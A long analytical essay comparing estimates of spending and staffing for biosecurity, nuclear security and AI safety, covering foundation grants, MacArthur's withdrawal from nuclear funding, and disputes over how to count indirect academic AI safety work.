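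The cross-check assumed that 1% of health philanthropy goes to biosecurity, a share the contractor had derived partly from the mistaken US figure. This makes the cross-check less reassuring. The totals for individual foundations don't have this problem, though they contain some double counting.

Four funders account for most of the money. The contractor estimated that the Wellcome Trust gives about $370 million a year, the Gates Foundation $330 million, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) $180 million and the Novo Nordisk Foundation $110 million. CEPI funds vaccine development partly with money from the Gates Foundation, but the contractor could not tell how much of CEPI's spending came from there.

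The survey divides foundation giving by area as follows.

| Area | Annual grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid vaccine development | $309 million | 30% |
| Disease surveillance | $205 million | 20% |
| Research on how pathogens cause disease | $197 million | 19% |
| Treatments | $142 million | 14% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | $114 million | 11% |
| Work aimed at the worst pandemics | $38 million | 4% |
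| Everything else | $31 million | 3% |

This breakdown is rougher than the total because it assumes that each foundation splits its money equally among its main areas. An earlier version counted a foundation's whole budget once for every area it worked in, until another reader spotted the mistake. The corrected table may still be far off, since a separate source puts philanthropic funding for antimicrobial resistance at $200 million to $230 million a year, about twice the amount shown here.

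The 4% for the worst pandemics needs particular care because the contractor calculated it by adding up money from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Coefficient Giving accounted for $30 million, a donor group called Effective Giving for $10 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Founders Pledge together for $2.7 million. The contractor guessed that these donors supply more than 80% of philanthropic money for GCBRs, but that share is partly a result of the method, since the contractor had largely defined the category by who was giving.

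Other evidence supports it, however. The contractor looked for groups outside the movement that work specifically on GCBRs and found few, apart from policy organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative that also appeared to receive Coefficient Giving's money. Lewis wrote in 2020 that Coefficient Giving made the great majority of explicit GCBR grants. These judgements aren't fully independent, because Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, gave feedback on both Lewis's report and the survey.

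Totals for philanthropy leave out some relevant money. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and the contractor's best guess was that members of their industry consortium pay for this screening themselves. Grants for work on AI and biological weapons may be counted in AI safety budgets. The contractor also expected most money specifically for GCBRs to come from governments, especially the US government, but had no figure for it. Direct spending on GCBRs from all sources is therefore probably well above $40 million, and it is below $500 million if Lewis's total is right.

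The other 96% of foundation money is still relevant, since a vaccine platform funded to fight influenza could also be valuable against something much worse. The contractor warned against using such figures to judge how well funded a particular intervention is, and preferred to look for combinations of pathogen, threat and location that nobody is covering. Most funders concentrate on natural outbreaks that resemble influenza, while donors in effective altruism concentrate on engineered pandemics with very high death rates. Both groups could give too little attention to smallpox, or to an engineered disease that falls short of a global catastrophe.

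Founders Pledge's view that the worst biological threats are especially neglected comes from its guide for donors, Christian Ruhl's *Global catastrophic biological risks*. Ruhl argues that the worst catastrophes would be disproportionately worse than other pandemics, so a sensible budget would give them more than a proportional share of the money.

Foundation grants for protective equipment, for example, are tiny compared with what is needed. The survey found about $4.4 million a year. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, have calculated that maintaining enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, according to 80,000 Hours. That is $2.5 billion a year, more than twice what all foundations give to biosecurity. Foundations could pay for better designs and for lobbying, but governments would have to buy the stockpile.

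### Spending since COVID-19 and the collapse of FTX

Public health spending tends to surge after a disaster and then fall as people forget it, a cycle that Lewis and others call panic and neglect. COVID-19 led many foundations to expand their biosecurity programmes, and the contractor cautioned that the 2024 figures reflected this period and that spending might not stay at that level.

By the time Ruhl wrote his guide, interest was already falling. Inglesby told him that people in government had "COVID fatigue" and were even less keen to prepare for something bigger. Ruhl found the same fatigue among traditional philanthropic funders. Biosecurity had also lost a major source of new money when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were funding work on catastrophic risks, went bankrupt in November 2022. Ruhl writes that its collapse and the withdrawal of other funders took millions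 of dollars out of the field. A loss of that size would be small for a government but serious for the few organisations that work specifically on GCBRs.

US biodefence spending has grown despite the fatigue, from $17 billion in 2019 to $24.3 billion in 2023 and $27 billion in 2026, if all three figures cover the same programmes. That is a 59% increase, though inflation accounts for around half of it. Most of the growth came before 2023, and since then spending has risen only slightly faster than prices. 80,000 Hours considers the increase modest for a country that has just been through a pandemic. It doesn't say whether the $27 billion is what the president requested or what Congress approved, and the two can differ greatly, as they did with the $88.2 billion request.

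Coefficient Giving has become more important among philanthropists since FTX collapsed. Its grants database listed $191 million in biosecurity grants by February 2024. Introducing a later interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said Snyder-Beattie's programme had paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, with hundreds of millions more to come. The survey's estimate of $30 million a year and the estimate of $40 million for all foundation grants aimed at the worst pandemics may therefore both be too low for 2026.

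The 2026 US budget also includes money for a Biothreat Radar Detection System. SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in samples such as wastewater, thinks the system could provide reliable early warning across the United States if the government sets it up well. Such sequencing could reveal a pathogen that spreads for years before anyone falls ill, which hospital-based surveillance would miss. Most of the system's funding should count towards a quality-adjusted total, whereas an equal increase in spending on the anthrax vaccine stockpile would add almost nothing.

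## Estimates of nuclear security spending and the MacArthur Foundation's exit

Private funding is easier to count for nuclear security than for biosecurity, because a handful of American foundations give most of it. Government spending is as hard to classify as it is in biosecurity. One US agency both maintains the country's warheads and runs programmes to keep bomb material away from terrorists, so an analyst has to decide how much of its budget makes nuclear war less likely. Published totals range from about $30 million a year for foundations alone to about $10 billion for all government work on nuclear risk, before any discount.

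### Estimates from 2013 to 2023

GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013) put foundation giving at about $31 million a year from 2010 to 2012. The figure comes from Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy working for the Hewlett Foundation. The five largest funders in 2012 were the MacArthur Foundation ($8.5 million), the Carnegie Corporation of New York ($6.5 million), the Ploughshares Fund ($5 million), Hewlett ($4 million) and the Sloan Foundation ($3 million). Together they gave $27 million, nearly nine tenths of the total.

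GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015) still put the total at about $30 million, although Sloan had left the field and Hewlett was leaving. GiveWell did not recount the field's spending and relied on its impression that the total had barely changed. Its list of funders supports that impression. MacArthur and Carnegie had each increased their funding to about $10 million, and adding the other remaining funders gives roughly $29 million, counting only the $5.5 million Ploughshares gave in grants and not its whole $8 million budget.

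The choice of which organizations to include matters more than these small changes. Both GiveWell totals leave out the Nuclear Threat Initiative because most of its money comes from sources other than foundations. Its 2015 budget was $17 million to $18 million, about 90% of it for nuclear weapons work, so including it would have raised the total by about half. The totals may also count some money twice, because Hewlett gave some of its largest nuclear grants to Ploughshares, which passes money on to other groups.

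80,000 Hours' *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016) introduced the organisation's first profile of the field. It welcomed the attention that governments and think tanks already gave the problem, but warned that this attention made it harder for one more person to influence the outcome. The profile estimated spending at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, adjusted for quality. According to a footnote, the world probably spent $10 billion or more on preventing nuclear war. 80,000 Hours discounted this figure because much of the money protected a single country or gave it an advantage over a rival, and much anti-proliferation work had little to do with wars involving hundreds of warheads.

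That range corresponds to a neglectedness score between 4 and 2. At a score of 4, nuclear security would be as neglected as biosecurity is on Gregory Lewis's later estimate, while at 2 it would have ten times the resources.

The most widely repeated estimate of private giving came six years later, when Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) put it at about $47 million a year. Toma used a grants database kept by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors. A fund run by Founders Pledge helped pay for the work. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors by Christian Ruhl, repeats the same total, so the two publications count as one estimate.

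The $47 million covers 2014 to 2020, which overlaps with the period for which GiveWell estimated $30 million. Giving may have grown, but much of the difference probably comes from what the database includes. Ruhl has called the database imperfect, and its largest grant under "nuclear issues" came from a US government body, for storing spent nuclear fuel in Maryland. Toma's total excludes government donors, but this grant suggests that the label covers a good deal besides preventing war. The GiveWell and Founders Pledge figures are therefore weak evidence that private funding rose by more than half.

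### How 80,000 Hours reached $1 billion

80,000 Hours published a new estimate in 2024, and this time listed some of the budgets behind it.

| Body | Annual budget | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | $25 billion | $19.8 billion for weapons modernisation, about $2.5 billion for nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism |
| US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $1 billion | Countering weapons of mass destruction |
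| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safety, security and verification | €200 million | Inspections and security, but also much work on power-station safety |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | $125 million | Preparing to enforce a ban on nuclear tests |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | $10 million | Nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons |
| US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance | $8 million | Arms-control agreements and checks on whether states keep them |

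From these, 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend something like $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. Without the weapons money, and with every other line counted in full, the listed items add up to a little under $4 billion. The other $6 billion or so has to come from agencies and countries missing from the list. Russia and China are the obvious candidates. Their finances are opaque, but 80,000 Hours guesses that they spend less than the United States, though perhaps not much less. If each spent about $3 billion, the total would be close to $10 billion, but 80,000 Hours doesn't show any such calculation.

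The largest exclusion is most of the NNSA's budget. 80,000 Hours considers the effect of weapons modernisation on risk unclear, and doubts that strategy drives the spending. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist, told its researchers that competition between the Navy, Army and Air Force shapes US military budgets far more than strategic considerations do. Someone who believes that a modern arsenal deters attack could reasonably add back the excluded $19.8 billion. That would raise gross spending to about $30 billion and lower its score from 2 to about 1.

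Others would subtract modernisation spending, because a new weapon could make nuclear war more likely, whereas most vaccine spending is at worst useless against the worst pandemics. If Gregory Lewis's arrows for biosecurity programmes were drawn for nuclear ones, some would point backwards, and even specialists disagree about which. 80,000 Hours described a US decision in early 2023 not to develop a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines as a possible success for risk reduction. After the profile appeared, an expert wrote in with reasons to think the missile might make war less likely. 80,000 Hours still leans towards its original view but says it is unsure. If one missile is this hard to judge, nobody can reliably say whether $19.8 billion of modernisation raises or lowers the risk of war.

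80,000 Hours then cuts the $10 billion to $1 billion, arguing that governments concentrate on terrorism and on stopping more countries from getting the bomb, aims that all nuclear states can share. Little of the money goes to preventing a large war between states that already have nuclear weapons. An example from Founders Pledge shows why that could justify a heavy discount. If a terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war would kill a billion, then preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable, other things being equal. The example leaves out the different probabilities of the two events, and the fact that nonproliferation also limits how many states could ever fight a nuclear war. The 10% share is a judgement, and 80,000 Hours calls itself "extremely uncertain" about the result.

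Its second reason for accepting $1 billion is that the figure is "in a similar ballpark" to its guess for pandemic prevention. That adds very little, because the pandemic figure is Lewis's unexplained $1 billion, which is also a guess. Later in the profile, 80,000 Hours compares the two fields and concludes that governments give them similar amounts of attention, but that similarity was partly an assumption rather than a finding.

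Both estimates start from roughly $10 billion, so the later one is lower than the 2016 range because it applies a steeper discount, and the drop is not evidence that governments cut spending. The limited budget evidence suggests that spending rose. GiveWell reported an NNSA budget of $12.6 billion in 2015, of which $1.9 billion was for nonproliferation. By the 2024 profile, the budget had doubled and the nearest comparable line had grown to about $2.5 billion, although that line may cover more activities. Funding for reducing risk had therefore grown in cash terms but fallen from about 15% of the agency's budget to 10%.

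In its older profile, 80,000 Hours called nuclear security less neglected than most of the problems it prioritises. In 2024, alongside the new figure, it described the risk of a large-scale nuclear catastrophe as "very neglected", though probably less so than risks from AI.

### Turning $1 billion into 20,000 workers

80,000 Hours also estimated how many people work on the problem. It had no headcount, so it divided $1 billion by a salary of $50,000 and got 20,000.

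The calculation is crude, as its authors admit. Salaries are only part of what an employer spends, and nuclear work also needs laboratories, detectors and travel. The 80,000 Hours scoring table allows $100,000 per worker, which would halve the figure to 10,000. More importantly, the $1 billion already reflects the 90% discount, so dividing it by a salary gives the equivalent number of fully relevant workers, not the number of people employed in the field. The same calculation with the $10 billion of gross spending would give 200,000. None of these figures provides a check on the spending estimate, because all of them are derived from it.

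The figures for nonprofits are closer to a count. The Arms Control Association, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Ploughshares Fund, three of the largest nonprofits in the field, have about 70 staff between them. 80,000 Hours guesses, based partly on an unpublished estimate, that another 30 or so people in the effective altruism community work on nuclear risk. These 100 people are only part of the non-governmental workforce, since they don't include staff at large employers such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and university centres. Private funding of $30 million would pay for about 300 workers at $100,000 each.

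A headcount also may not reflect an approaching shortage. About 40% of the NNSA's employees are eligible for retirement, and people in the field told 80,000 Hours that too few younger people are replacing them. A young specialist may therefore have a better chance of being useful than the spending total suggests.

### The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal

*Nuclear Challenges* puts the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear grants at $100 million between 2015 and 2020, on top of $460 million over the previous three decades. The foundation's exit took several years, though many accounts date it to 2020. At the end of 2020, the foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work, according to its *a year of critical work and tough calls*. It told the public in February 2021, according to its announcement of *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. It then spent about $30 million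 on a final round of grants, with the last payments due at the end of 2023.

Toma puts MacArthur's average giving at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of the $47 million total. MacArthur's own figure of $100 million over six years is nearly $17 million a year, which would be about 36%. Either way, the field lost about a third of its private funding. The loss came in stages, because MacArthur's final grants provided about $10 million a year from 2021 to 2023.

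Estimates of what remained differ, although they appear to start from the same database.

| Source | Before the exit | After the exit | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | $47 million | $42 million | Adds $10 million a year that a new funder planned to give |
| Founders Pledge | $47 million | About $30 million | Leaves out the new funder and rounds down from $32 million |
| 80,000 Hours | $50 million | $35 million, or $30 million in the summary | Rounds the Founders Pledge figures in two ways |

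Ruhl has elsewhere given a range of $30 million to $40 million and said that the order of magnitude matters more than the exact number. That is fair, but rounding can exaggerate the loss. Benjamin Todd's *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* describes a fall from $50 million to $30 million, or 40%, whereas the unrounded figures give a fall of 32%.

The new funder in Toma's estimate was Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It had hired Carl Robichaud, who used to run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, and expected to give about $10 million a year. According to Todd, the money was to come from the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grantmaking arm, and disappeared when FTX collapsed. Longview had about $500,000 left for nuclear weapons policy in 2023. Coefficient Giving did not replace the lost money, because it had raised its standard for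 new grants and chosen to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity. For the period just after MacArthur left, $32 million is therefore a better estimate than $42 million, provided the other funders kept giving as before.

Some groups were affected more than the averages suggest. Toma mapped grants between funders and recipients and found several organisations that relied on MacArthur and had few other major backers. She predicted with "very high confidence" a large and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. In February 2024, grantees interviewed for Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding* said that nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving, because it had so few other funders. Larger organisations had more time to adjust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative spent $19.5 million in 2022 against revenue of $14 million, but it had net assets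 of $79 million, enough to cover a deficit of that size for years.

### Why MacArthur left

A funder's departure makes a field more neglected, but it may also be a sign that money was achieving little there. MacArthur's stated reason is compatible with both interpretations. Its nuclear programme was a "Big Bet", one of the foundation's several large, time-limited programmes. In *hard choices and inspiring creativity*, foundation staff wrote that they "did not see a line of sight" to the programme's goals within the time allowed. In *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge of the programme, told Inside Philanthropy that the decision followed a midpoint review.

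MacArthur's goals were narrower than preventing nuclear war. From about 2016 it had concentrated on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed to make a nuclear bomb. The timing was poor because the United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Outside evaluators concluded that the strategy had no clear route to its goals, but warned against applying their findings to the rest of the field, which they had not assessed.

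People have still applied them more widely. SoGive, a group that assesses charities, considered funding nuclear work after the announcement and interviewed several experts. Most saw a great opportunity for donors, though many worked for organisations that wanted the money. In the comments on Todd's post, SoGive reported a minority view that MacArthur had kept funding work that was already failing and that some "creative destruction" might help. Another commenter replied that this criticism was about the uranium and plutonium strategy, and that internal politics and changing priorities had driven the complete withdrawal.

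The commenter's account of MacArthur's motives is secondhand. The evaluators' warning is firmer evidence, and it means that we can infer little from the exit about whether other nuclear work was effective. We may be able to infer something about policy work on fissile materials, where much government money also goes.

### The dispute over how much the exit matters

Vasco Grilo, who has estimated the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year, doubts that the loss of private money changed much. Grilo treats the older 80,000 Hours range of $1 billion to $10 billion as the 90% probability range of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve often used for quantities that could vary tenfold. This gives an average of $4.04 billion. Losing all $47 million of private funding would have reduced total spending by only 1.16%.

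MacArthur's share alone would be about 0.4%, too small to noticeably change the score on the 80,000 Hours scale. Even counting only philanthropic spending, the fall from $47 million to $32 million makes the field just a third of a point more neglected. The exit still severely harmed the organisations concerned.

Ruhl argued that the government figure is misleading because it probably includes reactor safety, the security of bomb materials and perhaps some upkeep of the weapons themselves, much of which has at best a distant connection with preventing war. Ruhl compared this to adding together spending on AI ethics and on making AI more capable, and concluding that AI safety is well funded. A better method would be to add up the relevant parts of the State Department's budget, the arms-control bureau and Defense Department bodies such as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which Ruhl expected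 to give a much lower total.

Grilo replied that most of the disputed work does help, because more nuclear-armed states make nuclear war more likely, nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, and faulty systems can cause accidents. The $1 billion to $10 billion range was also already meant to be quality-adjusted. Ruhl's method may not produce an especially low total either. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency alone has a budget of about $1 billion, so counting it in full would bring the sum to roughly the 2024 figure from 80,000 Hours. With $1 billion from governments, $47 million in private money would be about 4.5% of the total. The private share would approach a third only if relevant government spending were about $100 million.

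Grilo also objects to discounting existing spending by its effectiveness. Donors look at neglectedness because they don't yet know how effective more money would be, so applying the discount first assumes part of the answer. Grilo would rather compare particular projects, and cites Ruhl's estimate that doubling spending on nuclear security would save a life for every $1,550. That would make it about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, but a cost-effectiveness estimate is a different kind of evidence from a small budget.

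The case for private funding is stronger for work that governments won't pay for. Todd, who thinks philanthropists now neglect nuclear security more than AI safety or biosecurity, points to lobbying and to policy work that should not originate within a national government. GiveWell found that governments gave at most limited support to policy development, advanced training, advocacy and "track II" diplomacy, meaning unofficial meetings between analysts and current or former officials from different countries. MacArthur's departure removed far more than 1% of the funding in these areas. Founders Pledge adds that even private funders have neglected ways to stop a limited nuclear war from escalating, such as better crisis communication between governments. The NNSA's budget is almost no help in judging how neglected that work is.

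Private grants can also redirect public spending. Carnegie and MacArthur had funded research that, by most accounts, played a major role in passing the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. GiveWell credits the law with eliminating 7,514 warheads, around 15% of the American and Russian total at the time it passed. If the grants made even a modest difference to whether Congress acted, they were exceptionally cost-effective.

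But it is one of the field's greatest successes, so it is weak evidence about the average grant. Toma lists three later achievements: a series of summits on securing nuclear materials, the Iran deal and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and New START reached its expiry date in February 2026. These agreements may have reduced risk while they lasted, but donors can't assume that a policy success will be permanent.

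MacArthur's exit barely changed total spending on nuclear risk, as Grilo says, but Ruhl and Todd are right that the total is a poor guide to the work MacArthur supported. A donor choosing a policy project should give more weight to the philanthropic figure, after checking that no government already funds the same work. Someone ranking nuclear security against other fields has to count government spending too, even though much of it may be poorly targeted.

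### The figures in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the 80,000 Hours profile still gave its 2024 figures of about $1 billion in quality-adjusted spending and $30 million in philanthropy. It also described New START's expiry as a future event, although the treaty had expired nine months earlier. The figures are therefore best cited as 2024 estimates.

An even older estimate, Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, is still on Coefficient Giving's website with a note that some content may be outdated. It is the same investigation that GiveWell published in 2015, and it also puts foundation spending at about $30 million a year. The match with 80,000 Hours' current figure is a coincidence. The older figure dates from when MacArthur was one of the field's two largest funders, while the newer one is what remained of a broader count after MacArthur left.

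Of the five large funders in GiveWell's first list, Hewlett, Sloan and MacArthur have left. The MacArthur Foundation says its programme formally ended in 2024. Ploughshares remains active and asks supporters for year-end gifts in *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026).

Only large changes in funding since 2024 would alter the field's score. A new donor giving $10 million a year would raise private funding from about $32 million to $42 million and lower the philanthropic score by about a quarter of a point. If the NNSA had doubled its $2.5 billion for nonproliferation and related work, the government total would be $12.5 billion, of which $1.25 billion would count under 80,000 Hours' method, and the overall score would fall by only 0.2. Raising the share of government money judged to be on target from 10% to 30% would lower the score by almost a full point.

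## Estimates of AI safety spending and staff up to 2022

Until 2022, AI safety was small enough for one person to list most of its employers in a few days. Estimators had to decide how much of the world's AI research counted as safety work, whereas for biosecurity and nuclear security they have to work out what share of a huge government budget is relevant. Most counted only AI work intended to prevent a catastrophe. The field has grown a great deal since, so their figures are out of date.

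### Spending from 2014 to 2017

AI safety's neglectedness score of 8 comes from Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe, while companies and others spent billions on making it more powerful. Spending on safety was expected to reach $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015.

After rounding, both dollar figures match those in Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), so the two publications almost certainly report the same estimate. AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop, published Farquhar's work as a guest post. The version from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) breaks the totals down by type of work, in millions of dollars.

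| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research in companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research in nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

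In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, did nearly all AI safety work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, many of them small university projects with grants from the Future of Life Institute. Forecast spending for 2017 was about five times the 2014 level, which lowers the neglectedness score from 9.5 to 8.1.

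Farquhar included organisations that said they worked on AI safety, or that people in the field identified as doing so. If an organisation also did other work, Farquhar estimated what share of its projects concerned safety and counted that share of its budget. Farquhar counted spending in the year the work happened, which may be well after a funder announced the grant.

The figures for companies are the roughest. Farquhar talked to some company researchers and to researchers outside industry, estimated how much time individuals at the companies spent on safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the $1.6 million for 2016 covers about five people. Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents working on safety at the end of that year, most of whom had just arrived.

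Because of these salaries, the growth in spending also overstates the growth in effort. Several researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from nonprofits and universities, and Farquhar estimated that such a move could raise the cost of employing someone about tenfold. Spending would then rise sharply even if nobody new had joined the field.

Farquhar called the 2017 forecast "a very loose guess" and published two versions of it. The version in a chart in the same post is $10.5 million. It differs mainly because it includes an assumed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills to people in the field. The difference barely affects the score. A more important choice was to leave out researchers who worked on making AI systems verifiable or transparent for other reasons, and critics later focused on that omission.

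### The 2022 estimate of 300 people

Five years later, 80,000 Hours published a much longer profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022). Hilton estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chances of an existential catastrophe from AI. About two thirds did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy. Hilton put spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020.

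On the 80,000 Hours scoring table, a staff of 300 corresponds to a score of 7.0 and spending of $50 million to a score of 6.6. The staff and spending figures are for different years, though, and later recounts put 2022 spending well above $50 million.

Hilton estimated the headcount from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, by judging what proportion of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on existential risks from AI. The result could be too low if the database lacked some organisations, or too high if it listed people twice or kept those who had left. Hilton's 90% confidence interval was about 100 to 1,500 people. Those limits correspond to scores of 8.0 and 5.6, so the uncertainty about one year's headcount affects the score more than all the growth in spending from 2014 to 2017 did.

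One reader asked how the number could still be so low after AI had topped the effective altruism movement's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton replied that the definition was "quite strict". It excluded people still training for a career in AI safety and those whose work helped only indirectly. Hilton did not count the time spent writing the profile. It was unclear whether a safety organisation's operations staff belonged in the total, but Hilton thought such ambiguities mattered much less than errors in the data.

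The definition also excluded work on AI ethics and on lesser harms from AI. Hilton thought much of this work had little bearing on existential catastrophe, whereas a lot of ordinary biosecurity policy work helps against both major pandemics and the very worst ones. That is a fair reason to discount indirect work more heavily for AI than for biosecurity, but leaving it out altogether goes further and discounts it by 100%.

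### Safety spending compared with capabilities spending

Both 80,000 Hours profiles compare safety spending with spending on making AI systems more capable. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up the development of machine intelligence as on making it safe.

Hilton tried to estimate the larger figure, spending on AI capabilities. DeepMind's expenses for 2020 were about £1 billion, and Hilton guessed that this was a tenth of the total, which gives about £10 billion. For an upper limit, Hilton took the whole AI sector's 2021 revenue, about $340 billion. The profile's range was $1 billion to $340 billion a year.

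That is 20 to 6,800 times the $50 million spent on safety, and the £10 billion guess is about 250 times as much. Hilton wrote that even $1 billion would be around 100 times safety spending, which must be a slip, since it is 20 times $50 million. The upper limit is very generous because it counts company revenue rather than research spending. DeepMind's expenses include its own safety team, so some money is counted on both sides of the comparison.

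Whatever its exact value, the ratio shows that the people building AI spend far more on making it powerful than on making it safe. It does not measure how much good another dollar for safety would do. In the 80,000 Hours formula, neglectedness depends only on what the world already spends on the problem. With $50 million going to safety, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase whether capabilities spending is $1 billion or $340 billion.

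Capabilities spending can also affect the value of safety work by speeding up AI progress. Faster progress may make a catastrophe more likely, which raises the score for scale, or leave less time for research, which could lower the score for solvability. An analyst who has already adjusted those scores and then treats the ratio of capabilities to safety spending as further evidence is counting these effects twice.

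Comparing a problem's budget with its importance is more useful to a donor than looking at the budget alone. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *is ai safety still neglected* assumes that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a budget does the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the problem divided by its current budget. If AI risk is ten times as large a problem as biological risk, it should receive ten times as much money, and until it does, the next dollar does more good if spent on AI risk.

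A field with a tiny budget is not necessarily short of money. Wiblin's profile reported a surplus of funding for technical safety research in 2017 and a shortage of people able to do it, although some less conventional groups, such as MIRI, still needed donations.

Comparing safety work with capabilities work also assumes that the two are separate. A reader of Hilton's profile pointed out that research on making models more robust or easier to interpret also makes them easier to sell and may bring powerful AI sooner. Hilton agreed that the concern was real but doubted that the world would be safer without such research. If the two kinds of work overlap, some research that nobody labels as safety may also reduce the risk, and the early estimates left it out.

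### The dispute over academic research

Leech (2020), then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that these estimates missed a great deal of useful work in universities. Leech quoted Farquhar's $9.09 million and the 80,000 Hours figure of fewer than 100 people, and wrote that such figures had once been persuasive reasons to work on AI safety.

The argument starts from the size of the field. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. Even if a tiny fraction of their work helps to control very advanced AI, it could match the output of the few hundred people who work on the problem deliberately. Leech estimated the fraction with this formula:

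relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety, such as making existing systems reliable. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose 90% of academic AI work is on capabilities and 2% is on short-term safety, 5% of the capabilities work also helps with short-term safety, and a tenth of all this short-term safety work helps with the long-term problem. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that such work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, so the 585 would be equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers. That is about the size of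 the whole field in most estimates of the time.

SL is a factor in both terms, so the result is proportional to it. If only 1% of short-term safety work carries over to the long-term problem, the estimate falls from 117 to 12. Leech gave examples of academic work that had carried over, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. But nobody had measured the proportion, and Leech expressed high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in the particular estimates.

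Several commenters accepted the argument but thought 80% was too small a discount. One expected the hardest parts of the problem to need focused attention, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. This commenter noted that Leech's nine academic contributions spanned two decades, and named two by dedicated researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were just examples that had come to mind. Another commenter, who was deploying AI models in hospitals, said that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did little to reveal how the models actually worked.

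Even under this criticism, academics produce 30% of the value. Adding their share to a total that covers only dedicated researchers would increase that total by 43% and lower the neglectedness score by 0.3. If academics contributed as much as the dedicated field, as Leech thought plausible, the score would fall by 0.6. Both changes are small compared with the four-point gap that 80,000 Hours looks for between problems. Academic work would have to be worth about nine times as much as dedicated work to lower the score by two points, and none of the commenters suggested a ratio close to that.

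Publication counts are much higher under a broad definition of the field. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, reports about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 5,000 a year. Leech used a review of the dedicated field that found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019. ETO's total includes topics such as gender bias and algorithmic fairness, most of which Hilton would exclude. Even so, it is a small part of all AI research.

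Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied to Leech that almost every problem benefits from indirect effort, so counting it for AI alone would make AI look less neglected by comparison. He argued that Leech's result should lower AI's ranking only if AI safety gets more help from related research than other problems do. Todd expected counting indirect effort to matter most for fields that look very small, so it would probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change. Another commenter said that nobody considers animal welfare well funded just because thousands of academics study animals.

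Todd's principle is right, but the published figures for AI and biosecurity don't follow it. Most of Lewis's $1 billion for biosecurity is indirect effort, while the $50 million for AI safety covers only work aimed at the worst risks. Comparing the two makes biosecurity look 20 times as well funded as AI safety. If both figures covered only direct effort, biosecurity would have less than $500 million, so the ratio would be below ten. If both included indirect effort, and academics doubled AI's total, the ratio would be ten. AI safety was still more neglected than biosecurity around 2020, but by roughly half as much as the usual figures suggest.

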